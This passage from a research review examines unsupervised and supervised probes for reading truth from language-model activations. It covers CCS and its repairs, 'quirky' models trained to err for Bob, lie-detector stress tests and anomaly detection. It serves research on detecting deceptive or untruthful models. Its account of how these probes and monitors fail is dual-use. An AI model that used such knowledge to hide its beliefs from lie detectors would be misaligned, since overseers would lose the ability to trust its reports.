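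This result is the most relevant to simulated beliefs but also the least secure. It did not appear in either T5 model, and *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) reports that CCS remained accurate in the same test on three other models. The result is also harder to interpret because the prompts ended with "Alice says" followed by a choice. For a text about a company, the wrong choice is what Alice would say, so a probe that picked it may have been judging that sentence correctly.

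Farquhar and colleagues also tried to show that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to a wrong hypothesis, the model or a bug. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a 90–95% probability of being true. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence that salient features can mislead CCS, but much weaker evidence that simulated beliefs do. Canavan and colleagues have since examined salient features in conditions closer to real use.

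### Ordinary prompts also change the result

Two further experiments added no distractor. One tested three wordings that a researcher might reasonably choose for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first wording asked only whether an answer was true or false. The second added instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third gave those same instructions to a fictional Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did poorly with the first wording and better with the other two, so the improvement did not depend on the professor. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and accuracy on T5 was mostly at chance.

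Farquhar and colleagues argue that if these methods detected knowledge, such instructions shouldn't matter. This assumes that the model represents the truth of an answer in the same way under every prompt. It may not, since Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive system prompt can change a truth probe's output. The probe might then be working properly on a representation that has changed. Either way, a supervisor without labels has no principled way to choose the wording, and identifying the best-scoring wording requires labels.

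The other experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA. If two methods are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency loss adds little, because PCA does not use it. But the two methods could also share errors because the model itself is wrong about some questions, since any method that reads the model's representation of truth will repeat those mistakes.

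### How much the contrast pairs contribute

The original CCS results are better evidence that the consistency loss adds little, because contrast-pair PCA and the clustering method nearly matched CCS. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) concludes that CCS's performance comes mostly from building the pairs, and that standard methods that look for large differences can then find truth.

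Emmons compares this to earlier work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", applied PCA to the differences between their embeddings, and found that a single direction, corresponding to gender, captured most of the variation. Emmons cautions that ten pairs is a small set and that the published examples may make the result look better than it is.

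Emmons also suggests that the bias term, which CCS has and the other two methods lack, could explain the small remaining gap. But Fry and colleagues showed that the bias cancels when CCS compares the two halves of a pair, so it could help only indirectly, by changing which weights training finds.

Random probes show how far the pairs can go with no training at all. On some easy datasets, Roger found that probes left at their random starting weights were 75% accurate on average, once the better of the two signs had been chosen. A short calculation suggests what this means. If truth accounts for a share *s* of the variation in the differences and the rest is spread over many directions, a random probe should be right with probability

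$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

This equals 75% when *s* is one half, so truth may account for about half of the variation between the two members of a pair on these datasets. Burns replied that training still matters. In the settings where random probes did best, CCS raised accuracy from about 75% to 95%, removing four fifths of the errors.

Training clearly improves on a random direction, but this does not show that consistency is responsible. On Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means did about as well as CCS, often had a higher average, and varied much less between runs. Schouten and Bloem's experiments with one loss at a time also give reason to doubt that consistency is responsible, and the pleasantness direction they found on COPA is a natural counterpart to the Banana result.

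### How many truth-like features there are

Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued in 2023 that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe identifies truth, after finding that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. For example, the feature "most people believe this" would pass the consistency test, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. Further rules of logic would rule out many arbitrary features, including most divisions by Banana and Shed, but not the beliefs of someone who is consistent but wrong.

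Burns expects a model to represent only a few truth-like features because few would be useful to it. It might often be useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt required it. Burns usually imagines that one to three bits of information would be enough to identify which feature is truth, which means choosing among two to eight candidates. He thinks even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

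Roger gave a counterexample in which the number of candidates grows exponentially. Suppose a model represents *d* independent facts, each along its own axis, and represents the negation of a fact as the opposite point on the same axis. With three facts, "Paris is in France" is (1, 0, 0) and "Paris is not in France" is (−1, 0, 0). "Cats are mammals" is (0, 1, 0) and "Seven is prime" is (0, 0, 1). Now take any direction whose three weights are each 1 or −1. It gives every statement and its negation opposite values, so leaving aside the subtraction of averages, it is perfectly consistent. Scaling up the weights makes it as confident as we like. There are 2³ = 8 such directions:

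| Direction | Paris is in France | Cats are mammals | Seven is prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | true | true | true |
| (1, 1, −1) | true | true | false |
| (1, −1, 1) | true | false | true |
| (1, −1, −1) | true | false | false |
| (−1, 1, 1) | false | true | true |
| (−1, 1, −1) | false | true | false |
| (−1, −1, 1) | false | false | true |
| (−1, −1, −1) | false | false | false |

Only the top row is correct. Ten independent facts already give 1,024 directions, the most that Burns considered, and 100 give about 10³⁰. Labels can narrow the choice, but only for the facts they cover. If people label the statements about Paris and cats, two directions remain, and they give opposite answers about seven. The supervisor's original problem remains, because the unlabelled facts are the ones nobody can check.

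Roger doubts that real models store facts in this way. He thinks they more likely store groups of facts that tend to go together, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. A model could then represent truth as the right combination of groups, but other combinations would be just as consistent. With hundreds of groups, there would still be an astronomical number of consistent combinations.

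He proposes that a supervisor flag a plan as possibly bad if any consistent and prominent direction separates it from plans known to be good. The supervisor then doesn't need to find the one correct direction. If truth is among these directions, no bad plan gets through, though there will be some false alarms. The method depends on the prominence requirement, because if all eight directions in the table were used, at least one would count against each unlabelled statement, and the supervisor would flag everything.

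Roger also looked for multiple directions in a real model by training CCS on UnifiedQA 20 times in succession, forcing each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the series, from 92% to 91% after the first step. Roger concluded that choosing between the candidates would take at least 20 bits of information, since combinations of good directions are often good too. Burns objected that different directions need not be different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many planes can divide them and all give the same answers.

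In another of Roger's tests, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy after he removed a single direction from the activations, the difference between the averages for true and false statements. Burns took this as a hint that there is just one truth-like feature. But a commenter built artificial data with two independent features that both predicted truth, and removing the difference in averages made linear probes fail there too. So the result may reflect geometry more than anything about language models. The important question is how often the 20 probes disagree on questions without labels, and their agreement on ordinary benchmarks can't answer it.

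Farquhar and colleagues expect many candidates for a different reason. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs would be roughly consistent, so adding consistency rules would not remove them. Burns's proposed test, which looks for uncertainty on questions beyond human ability, would not reliably rule them out because, as commenters pointed out, people can be confidently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues add that a superhuman model might also simulate another superhuman system, or a near-copy of itself that is wrong about the point in question, and neither would show the uncertainty the test looks for.

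Burns also considered a model that represents what a deceptive AI would say. He suggested comparing that feature with the model's own beliefs to see where they disagree. A deceptive system has to keep track of its lies, so its own representations should predict the disagreements better than the honest feature's would. Nobody had tested this when he proposed it, and it assumes that a search has already found both features.

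Christiano worried less about rival features. He argued that if truth is a simple linear direction, an answer designed to look true should be much more complicated, and that stricter consistency checks could rule out anything in between.

Role-play gives some indirect evidence that a truth-like reading can depend on who is speaking. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing lie-detection probes and found that many could not reliably flag the characters' falsehoods, particularly when the task was to tell correct from incorrect answers under the same persona. A single feature for "true according to the current speaker" would produce similar failures, so the results do not establish that models hold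 many separate truth-like features. Such a feature would fit Burns's expectation of a small number, but it would still not represent the model's own knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ask for an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has recovered. Without one, even a short list of candidate features would not be enough. They thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and about 70% likely that unsupervised consistency methods in general would not.

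### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractors before fitting the probe. Ordinary CCS subtracts averages taken over the whole dataset. Their method, cluster normalization, first groups similar questions, then subtracts each group's own averages and divides by the group's standard deviation.

The Banana example shows why this can work. Suppose truth contributes +1 or −1 to each version along one direction, and a distractor, the combination of answer word and last word, contributes +3 or −3 along another. The differences within pairs are then ±2 for truth and ±6 for the distractor, so PCA finds the distractor. Subtracting the average of all "Yes" versions doesn't remove it, because half of them have +3 (Banana) and half have −3 (Shed), so the average is zero. Within the Banana group, every "Yes" version has +3 and every "No" version has −3, so subtracting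 the group's own "Yes" and "No" averages reduces the distractor to 0. The truth contribution remains, because about half the correct answers in the group are "Yes".

Grouping the questions by truth would defeat the purpose, so Laurito and colleagues average the activations of the two versions of each question before clustering them. Averaging cancels out truth, which has opposite values in the two versions, but keeps the word "banana", which is the same in both.

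They tested the method on film reviews with random words added, using the model Mistral-7B.

| Method | Accuracy with ordinary normalization | Accuracy with cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A supervised probe reached 0.94 on the same data, so cluster normalization closed more than half of the gap between each unsupervised method and the supervised one. It also helped on five other models. Laurito and colleagues used it only for training and applied ordinary normalization to the test questions, because a new question may not belong to any of the clusters found in training.

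Cluster normalization suits distractors that are unrelated to truth. Human opinion is a harder case because it is usually right. If people answered 90% of questions correctly, and the method grouped together all the questions to which they would say "Yes", about 90% of the correct answers in that group would be "Yes". Subtracting the group's averages would then remove most of the truth signal along with the human one. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* found that an imbalance this large can badly damage CCS. Small groups, which can contain as few as five questions, may also be unbalanced by chance. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating.

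### Adding more properties of truth

Another repair is to require more of a truth direction than opposite scores for opposite answers. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, began developing such a method in spring 2023 and named it VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It extends contrast-pair PCA by looking for a direction *w* of length 1 that maximizes a weighted sum of four terms:

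$$w^\top\big(\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\big)\,w$$

The confidence term is large when statements are spread widely along the direction. The invariance term penalizes differences between paraphrases of the same statement, since rewording a claim should not change whether it is true. The consistency term is large when the two halves of a contrast pair tend to fall on opposite sides. The supervision term uses any available labels and is large when the average true statement is far from the average false one. With only the supervision term, the method finds the difference-in-means direction. With equal weights on confidence and consistency and zero weight on the other terms, it reduces to contrast-pair PCA. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, so the method doesn't need a random starting point.

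EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's, across 12 tasks. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 with its best settings, compared with 0.63 for difference in means and 0.611 for contrast-pair PCA.

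EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The overall gain was small, and the results for the individual terms are more informative. Variance was important, although the team had expected otherwise because nothing about truth requires it. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly if at all. Negation consistency, the property that motivated CCS, hurt performance on average across all layers, and the best settings gave it no weight. The test may have been somewhat unfair to the method, because the probes read activations after an answer had been added to the prompt, and the quirky models' fine-tuning had not covered that position.

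Later work by Burns and others on training strong models with weak supervision also found paraphrase invariance unhelpful. EleutherAI still thinks it is worth trying again on more capable models, which should be better at recognizing when two differently worded statements mean the same thing. But a person simulated by the model would recognize this too, so paraphrase invariance could remove distracting features that depend on wording without separating the model's knowledge from anyone else's.

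## Supervised and unsupervised probes compared on the same tasks

In the 2022 tests by Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a supervised probe. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised probe (4.0 of 16.5 points). Measured from uncalibrated prompting, which averaged 62.8%, it closed 40% of the gap (8.4 of 20.9 points). A quarter is the fairer figure, because calibration assumes only that both answers are equally common, which CCS also assumes when it subtracts the group averages. The share varied a lot between models, and was about half for T5 but negative for RoBERTa, where CCS did worse than calibrated prompting.

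### What labels teach besides truth

Burns and colleagues call the supervised result a ceiling, as do Canavan and colleagues in their 2026 stress tests. But a supervised probe can beat CCS without reading the model's knowledge any better, because it also learns from the labels how the task is defined. For example, whether a film review that praises the photography but complains about the plot counts as positive depends on the dataset's labelling criteria. A supervised probe learns those criteria from a few hundred labelled reviews, which CCS doesn't have.

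Christiano raised this point soon after the paper came out. He wrote that the gap would look like a negative result for CCS if the supervised probe only recovered the model's honest answers. But the labels probably also taught the probe the task, which makes the gap much harder to interpret.

The model T0 provides a partial test of Christiano's explanation, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets and it had already learned how most of the tasks were defined. Calibrated prompting on T0 reached 90.5%, the same as the supervised probe, so labels gave the probe no advantage over prompting. This fits the explanation, though T0 had also seen some of the test questions. But CCS reached only 77.6% on T0, so a missing task definition can't be the whole reason CCS is less accurate. Training CCS on all the datasets together raised its accuracy on T0 to 84.8%, although the same change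 made almost no difference on average for the other models.

A supervised probe has less of an advantage over an unsupervised one when its training labels come from questions unlike those in the test. This would also be the case in scalable oversight, where a supervisor would have labels only for easy questions but would need the probe to work on harder ones.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

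Mallen and colleagues built such a test from twelve datasets of yes-or-no questions, covering arithmetic, cities, book authors, school science, review sentiment and whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned eight open models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained "Bob".

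Bob's rules imitate plausible errors. When adding numbers, he increases the first digit of the true sum by one, so he accepts 25 + 31 = 66 and rejects 56. He assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital, which is often right. When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he goes by whether the second contains a word such as "no" or "never".

Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty. They used the size of the smaller number for most arithmetic tasks, population for questions about cities, and how badly a family of other models predicted the answers for the text tasks. They called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them against the true answers to Bob's hard ones. This checks whether a probe still works when the questions are harder and the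 model has stopped answering truthfully.

CCS and contrast-pair PCA use activations from an answer appended to the question, while ordinary supervised probes use activations from the end of the question itself. To make the comparison fair, Mallen and colleagues also gave the supervised methods contrast pairs, concatenating the activations for the two answers.

### How much of the gap each probe recovered

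They scored the probes by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a strong ceiling that a probe covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers in Bob's contexts, which has an average AUROC of 0.53 when scored against the truth. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which averages 0.87 on her hard questions. A PGR of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.53 + 0.75 × 0.34, or about 0.79. The table converts the other averages the same way.

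| Probe | Training questions | PGR | AUROC on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy, labelled | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy, labelled | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CCS | Alice's easy | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | Alice's easy | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | All questions | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.15 | 0.58 |

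When trained on the same questions, the best supervised probe beat both unsupervised ones by about 0.07 AUROC on average across eleven datasets. The twelfth was left out because its easy questions all had the same answer. The difference varied widely between datasets. On review sentiment, CCS recovered 0.93 of the gap and logistic regression 0.92. On addition, PCA recovered 0.92 and logistic regression 0.81. A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the average difference between CCS and logistic regression comes from three datasets, on capitals, hemispheres and sentence implication.

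PGR is misleading on some datasets. On the capitals dataset, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so dividing by this small difference turned an AUROC of roughly 0.6 for CCS into a PGR of −6.68. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs before calculating the overall PGR.

In later layers, supervised probes sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the truth, so the choice of layer mattered. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best score on the training distribution. The unsupervised probes, CCS and PCA, rarely followed Bob's answers at any layer. Their scores on Alice's easy questions also predicted their scores on Bob's questions well, while the prediction was much worse for supervised probes. This predictability is useful in practice because a supervisor can measure performance on easy questions but not on hard ones.

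But it may not extend to ordinary changes of context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS directions often work decently when a question stands alone, but often do worse than chance after a long conversation, even on generic factual questions.

### Why more unlabelled data made CCS worse

Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because they can train on questions nobody can label. But when Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and PCA on all the questions, instead of only those people could label, the PGR fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and from 0.54 to 0.36 for PCA, even though they used correct labels to choose the sign. They conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

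One plausible reason is that the extra data separates truth from the model's output. The two match in Alice's contexts but differ in Bob's, and "what the model will answer" satisfies the consistency rule just as well as truth does. A probe that found this feature would score close to the floor on Bob's hard questions, and CCS scored 0.58, not far above it. The subtraction results suggest this more strongly. The floor there was 0.37, and CCS trained on all questions scored about 0.42, which is below chance, as expected of a probe that partly tracks Bob's answers.

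When the training prompts mix "Alice" and "Bob", the names could also act as distractors, like "Banana" and "Shed" in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

Hard questions may make the problem worse if true and false answers differ less in the activations. Schouten and Bloem showed that the confidence loss pushes CCS towards high-variance directions, which helps only if truth is one of them.

An experiment that varied the prompts' wording supports the idea that truth has to be prominent. Using Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single wording of each task with a mixture of at least ten. They then put varied wordings inside a standard frame that ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" The table gives the PGR on Bob's hard questions.

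| Probe and training questions | One wording | Mixed wordings | Mixed wordings in a standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, Alice's easy | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CCS, all questions | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| Contrast-pair PCA, all questions | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |

Mixed wordings barely affected the supervised probe but left the unsupervised probes no better than the floor. Asking about factual correctness more than restored the unsupervised probes' performance, and PCA on unlabelled data slightly outperformed logistic regression. Difference in means still did better, at 0.78. These results come from only one model, but they suggest that the unsupervised probes collapsed on all the data partly because of what the prompt makes prominent.

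### Flagging an unusual state

A supervisor might settle for a warning that the model has stopped tracking the truth. Mallen and colleagues built an anomaly detector to give this warning, without using any of Bob's questions. They collected the probe's score at every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's scores were from that normal pattern. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the scores usually vary together. If two layers nearly always agree, for example, a question on which they disagree counts as unusual even if neither score is extreme.

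The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Detectors built on CCS and PCA scores reached 0.90 and 0.91, so labels mattered less for this task than for recovering the answers.

However, every truthful prompt in the original task included "Alice", so a detector could do well by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each kind of behaviour and tested detectors on names absent from the detectors' training data. With a Mahalanobis detector on raw activations, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition. The average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors generally did well on arithmetic, but they averaged 0.53 on Llama's sentiment task, even though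 that model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

Mistral's detector also scored slightly higher when Bob's rule gave the right answer (0.83) than when it gave the wrong one (0.79), so the detector was picking up the kind of context rather than the error. A supervisor could use it to learn that something was unusual, but not whether the answer was wrong.

### How closely trained errors resemble real ones

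Fine-tuning gives researchers a model whose correct answers they know, but it may also make those answers unusually easy to recover. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 0.76 to 0.69 and CCS rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Training in the same errors by a different method thus cut the gap between the two probes by about half.

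They found that the truth stayed readable in Bob's contexts, but they doubt that this holds for every speaker a model can imitate. They consider it implausible that an ordinary model represents Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts. A model fine-tuned on two characters has far fewer speakers' knowledge to fit into its activations. Their models were also too weak to produce answers that people would struggle to check.

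The set-up also assumes that the model is truthful wherever people can check its answers. The quirky models therefore do not test the human simulator problem, in which a model answers correctly on every question people can label but never tracks the truth.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that were already censored. This makes the test less artificial, but it also makes careful comparisons harder. The researchers compared ten instructions and every layer to set up their truth probes, and picking the best combination is another way for labels to enter the method.

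### Judging which text is better

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on models that act as judges. For example, a model reads two summaries and says which is more coherent. Each contrast pair completes the judgement with "1" in one version and "2" in the other. The supervised probe is a logistic regression on the difference between the two versions' activations, and the unsupervised probe is contrast-pair PCA.

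On comparisons of chatbot answers, supervised and unsupervised probes both reached an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement with the majority of human raters. Maiya and colleagues also tested six other datasets, three on text quality and three on common sense. With 5,000 labelled comparisons, supervised probes generally matched the human labels better than unsupervised probes. The advantage was larger for qualities such as coherence and empathy than for common sense. This would be expected if supervised probes mostly learn the task definition from the labels, since raters' standards for empathy are harder to guess than the sensible ending of a story.

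The result reversed when the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the others. On Llama 3.1 70B, the unsupervised probe scored higher in 22 of 30 transfers and the supervised probe in five, with three ties. The table averages each probe's scores on the five datasets it was not trained on.

| Training dataset | Judgement | Supervised F1 | Unsupervised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | Quality of news summaries | 0.75 | 0.84 |
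| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| HANNA | Quality of short stories | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| ROCStories | More consistent story ending | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MCTACO | More sensible answer about a passage | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CaTeRS | Which event came first | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Supervised probes trained on ROCStories and MCTACO transferred as well as the unsupervised ones. Supervised probes transferred worse when their labels captured something narrower, such as how raters score a summary or how to put events in order. So labels do not always harm transfer, but they can make a probe fit the details of one task. Most of the unsupervised directions were very similar across datasets, while the supervised ones had little in common.

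These results are stronger evidence about preference than about truth. The correct answer for chatbot replies and text quality is what human raters chose, so a human simulator would score perfectly. All the models had also been trained for chat, usually with preference learning, which may have made "the better answer" unusually prominent. The unsupervised directions matched only up to sign, so their high scores also depend on having the right sign. Removing either kind of direction from the activations hardly changed the models' judgements, so there is little evidence that the models use these directions to judge.

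### A newer comparison on common misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared CCS with supervised probes on TruthfulQA. They also asked each model for the probability that an answer was true. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
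| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The supervised probe scored higher than CCS on every model, but the gap was smaller on the two larger models, where CCS also scored 0.32 and 0.16 higher than asking the model. These gains are far larger than the four-point gain of 2022, partly because asking works badly on TruthfulQA. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2 7B scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a supervised classifier.

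The supervised probes did not transfer well, however. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, they averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-trained models. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that even mixtures of probes and tasks did not solve the problem of poor transfer. They were predicting whether a model's own answer would be correct, whereas Cho and colleagues gave models ready-made answers, so the two results may not conflict. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports reasonable generalization with limited supervision.

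Cho and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty. If the direction for correctness changes between datasets, a method without labels also has to find the new direction. Maiya and colleagues' results show that this is sometimes easy, at least for preferences.

### Does simplicity matter more than labels?

If Christiano is right that supervised and unsupervised probes both depend on the model representing truth simply, the choice between them should matter little in models that do.

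The quirky models meet this condition well. A linear probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts reached 0.862 on his hard questions, compared with 0.867 in Alice's, so truth was almost as easy to read when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. Even with this simple representation to find, logistic regression trained on Alice's easy questions reached only 0.79, CCS trained on the same questions 0.71, and CCS trained on all questions 0.58. The choice of training questions made the larger difference for CCS. Training it on all questions instead of Alice's easy ones lowered its PGR by 0.39, while replacing it with logistic regression on Alice's easy questions raised PGR by 0.21.

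Supervised probes can miss a simple truth direction even more badly, as the probe trained only on allies did in the game that Jayabahu designed. The result also depended on how the model was trained. Two runs used the same base model and task and differed only in step size and batch size. Truth was perfectly readable in both, but the ally-trained probe scored 0.056 in one and 0.815 in the other.

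Christiano's fuller version of the argument is consistent with this. He wrote that the important question is whether truth is simpler to read out than the answer that would minimize the training loss, and he thought the odds that it is were better than even. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the prescribed answer are both simple, so simplicity cannot be used to choose between them.

A model may also represent truth simply within one dataset but differently in another. Cho and colleagues found that correctness on TruthfulQA occupied only two to eight dimensions, and that comparing an activation with the average activations for correct and incorrect answers worked as well as a trained probe. With 25 labelled examples, this method reached 90% of its full score on GPT-2. Yet probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, where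 a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found similar variation between layers and kinds of task.

There is some evidence that the choice of method matters less in stronger models. In Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, the supervised probe's lead over CCS was 0.26 and 0.23 for the GPT-2 models but 0.07 and 0.14 for the 7-billion-parameter models. In the quirky models, average transfer to Bob's hard questions across all methods also improved with the capability of the base model. But Cho and colleagues' larger models had all received instruction training and their GPT-2 models had not, so size may not explain the smaller lead.

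## Tests closer to real use, and methods that combine labels with consistency

Most comparisons of probes use datasets that are easier than the cases real oversight would involve. In these datasets, truth tends to be the most prominent feature, true and false answers are equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties and tried supervised, unsupervised and combined methods on them. No method was reliable under any of the three conditions.

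### What each method could use

Canavan and colleagues imitated a task beyond human ability by giving the methods unlabeled examples of the task (the hard set) and labeled examples of a much simpler one (the easy set). The easy set contained only statements that one number is larger than another. The methods could not use information about which distracting features the hard set contained, how many of its claims were true, or whether a claim had a truth value.

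| Method | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting, random probe (baselines) | Not used | Not used |
| CCS, contrast-pair PCA, bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Without labels | Not used |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Not used | With labels |
| Combined loss, ensembles weighted by easy-task performance | Without labels | With labels |
| Ensembles weighted by consensus | Without labels | Not used |
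| Supervised probe, few-shot prompting with correct labels (ceilings) | With labels | Not used |

Few-shot prompting puts worked examples before the question, and in the bootstrapped version the model labels those examples itself. Another baseline used examples with random labels. The experiments with misleading features and unbalanced maths data used Llama 3.1 8B, those with unanswerable questions used Llama 3.1 70B, and those with malicious commands used both. The models had to judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning.

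Canavan and colleagues still used labels to set the sign of the unsupervised probes, so these probes could not score below 0.5 AUROC. This gave them an advantage over the easy-to-hard probe, which took its sign from the easy set and could score below 0.5. A reviewer of Burns's essay *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge…” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* objected to the same advantage in the 2022 results, where many supervised methods did worse than chance. In *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to set the sign without labels, which made CCS fully unsupervised. Burns and colleagues had only outlined this idea.

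### When another feature is more prominent than truth

The first test used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The prompt showed both solutions and included the claim that the first was more correct. One version also attributed the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random, to a professor. In other versions, one solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense.

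The professor's answer lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and a changed tense by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer had a larger effect because it is more salient. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately and inferred it from the drop in accuracy it is meant to explain.

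A professor's answer is also evidence about what is true. A small model that can't solve the problem without writing out the steps might reasonably represent that answer as more likely to be right. A probe whose output matches the professor's answer could then still be reading what the model represents as true, as with the Alice experiments.

The test on political claims avoids this problem. It used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, chosen so that factual accuracy and political leaning were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better. A small model may not know whether many of these claims are true, but political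 leaning would still be the wrong basis for answering a question about accuracy.

The easy-to-hard probe also failed here, even though it was trained on correct labels. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so training on the easy set did not penalize a probe that would respond to political leaning in other statements. Training on easy labels can rule out only features that vary within the easy set.

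A third test used comments from news sites and two features, toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the answers of every method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. This tests whether a prompt can direct a method to one feature instead of another, more than whether the method finds truth. That matters for oversight because a supervisor using a purely unsupervised method has little besides the prompt to direct it.

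Cluster normalization helped against random words but brought no appreciable gain when the distractor was the professor's answer. One likely reason is that the method must first group the questions by their distractor, which is harder in this case. Prompts containing "Banana" share a word, but prompts in which the professor agrees with the first solution share only a match between two numbers, and the numbers differ each time.

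### Training sets that are mostly true or mostly false

If every solution in the training set is wrong, subtracting the group averages should remove much of the truth signal that CCS and contrast-pair PCA look for. After the subtraction, the differences within pairs average to zero, so no linear probe can answer "No" to all the training questions, even though "No" is always correct.

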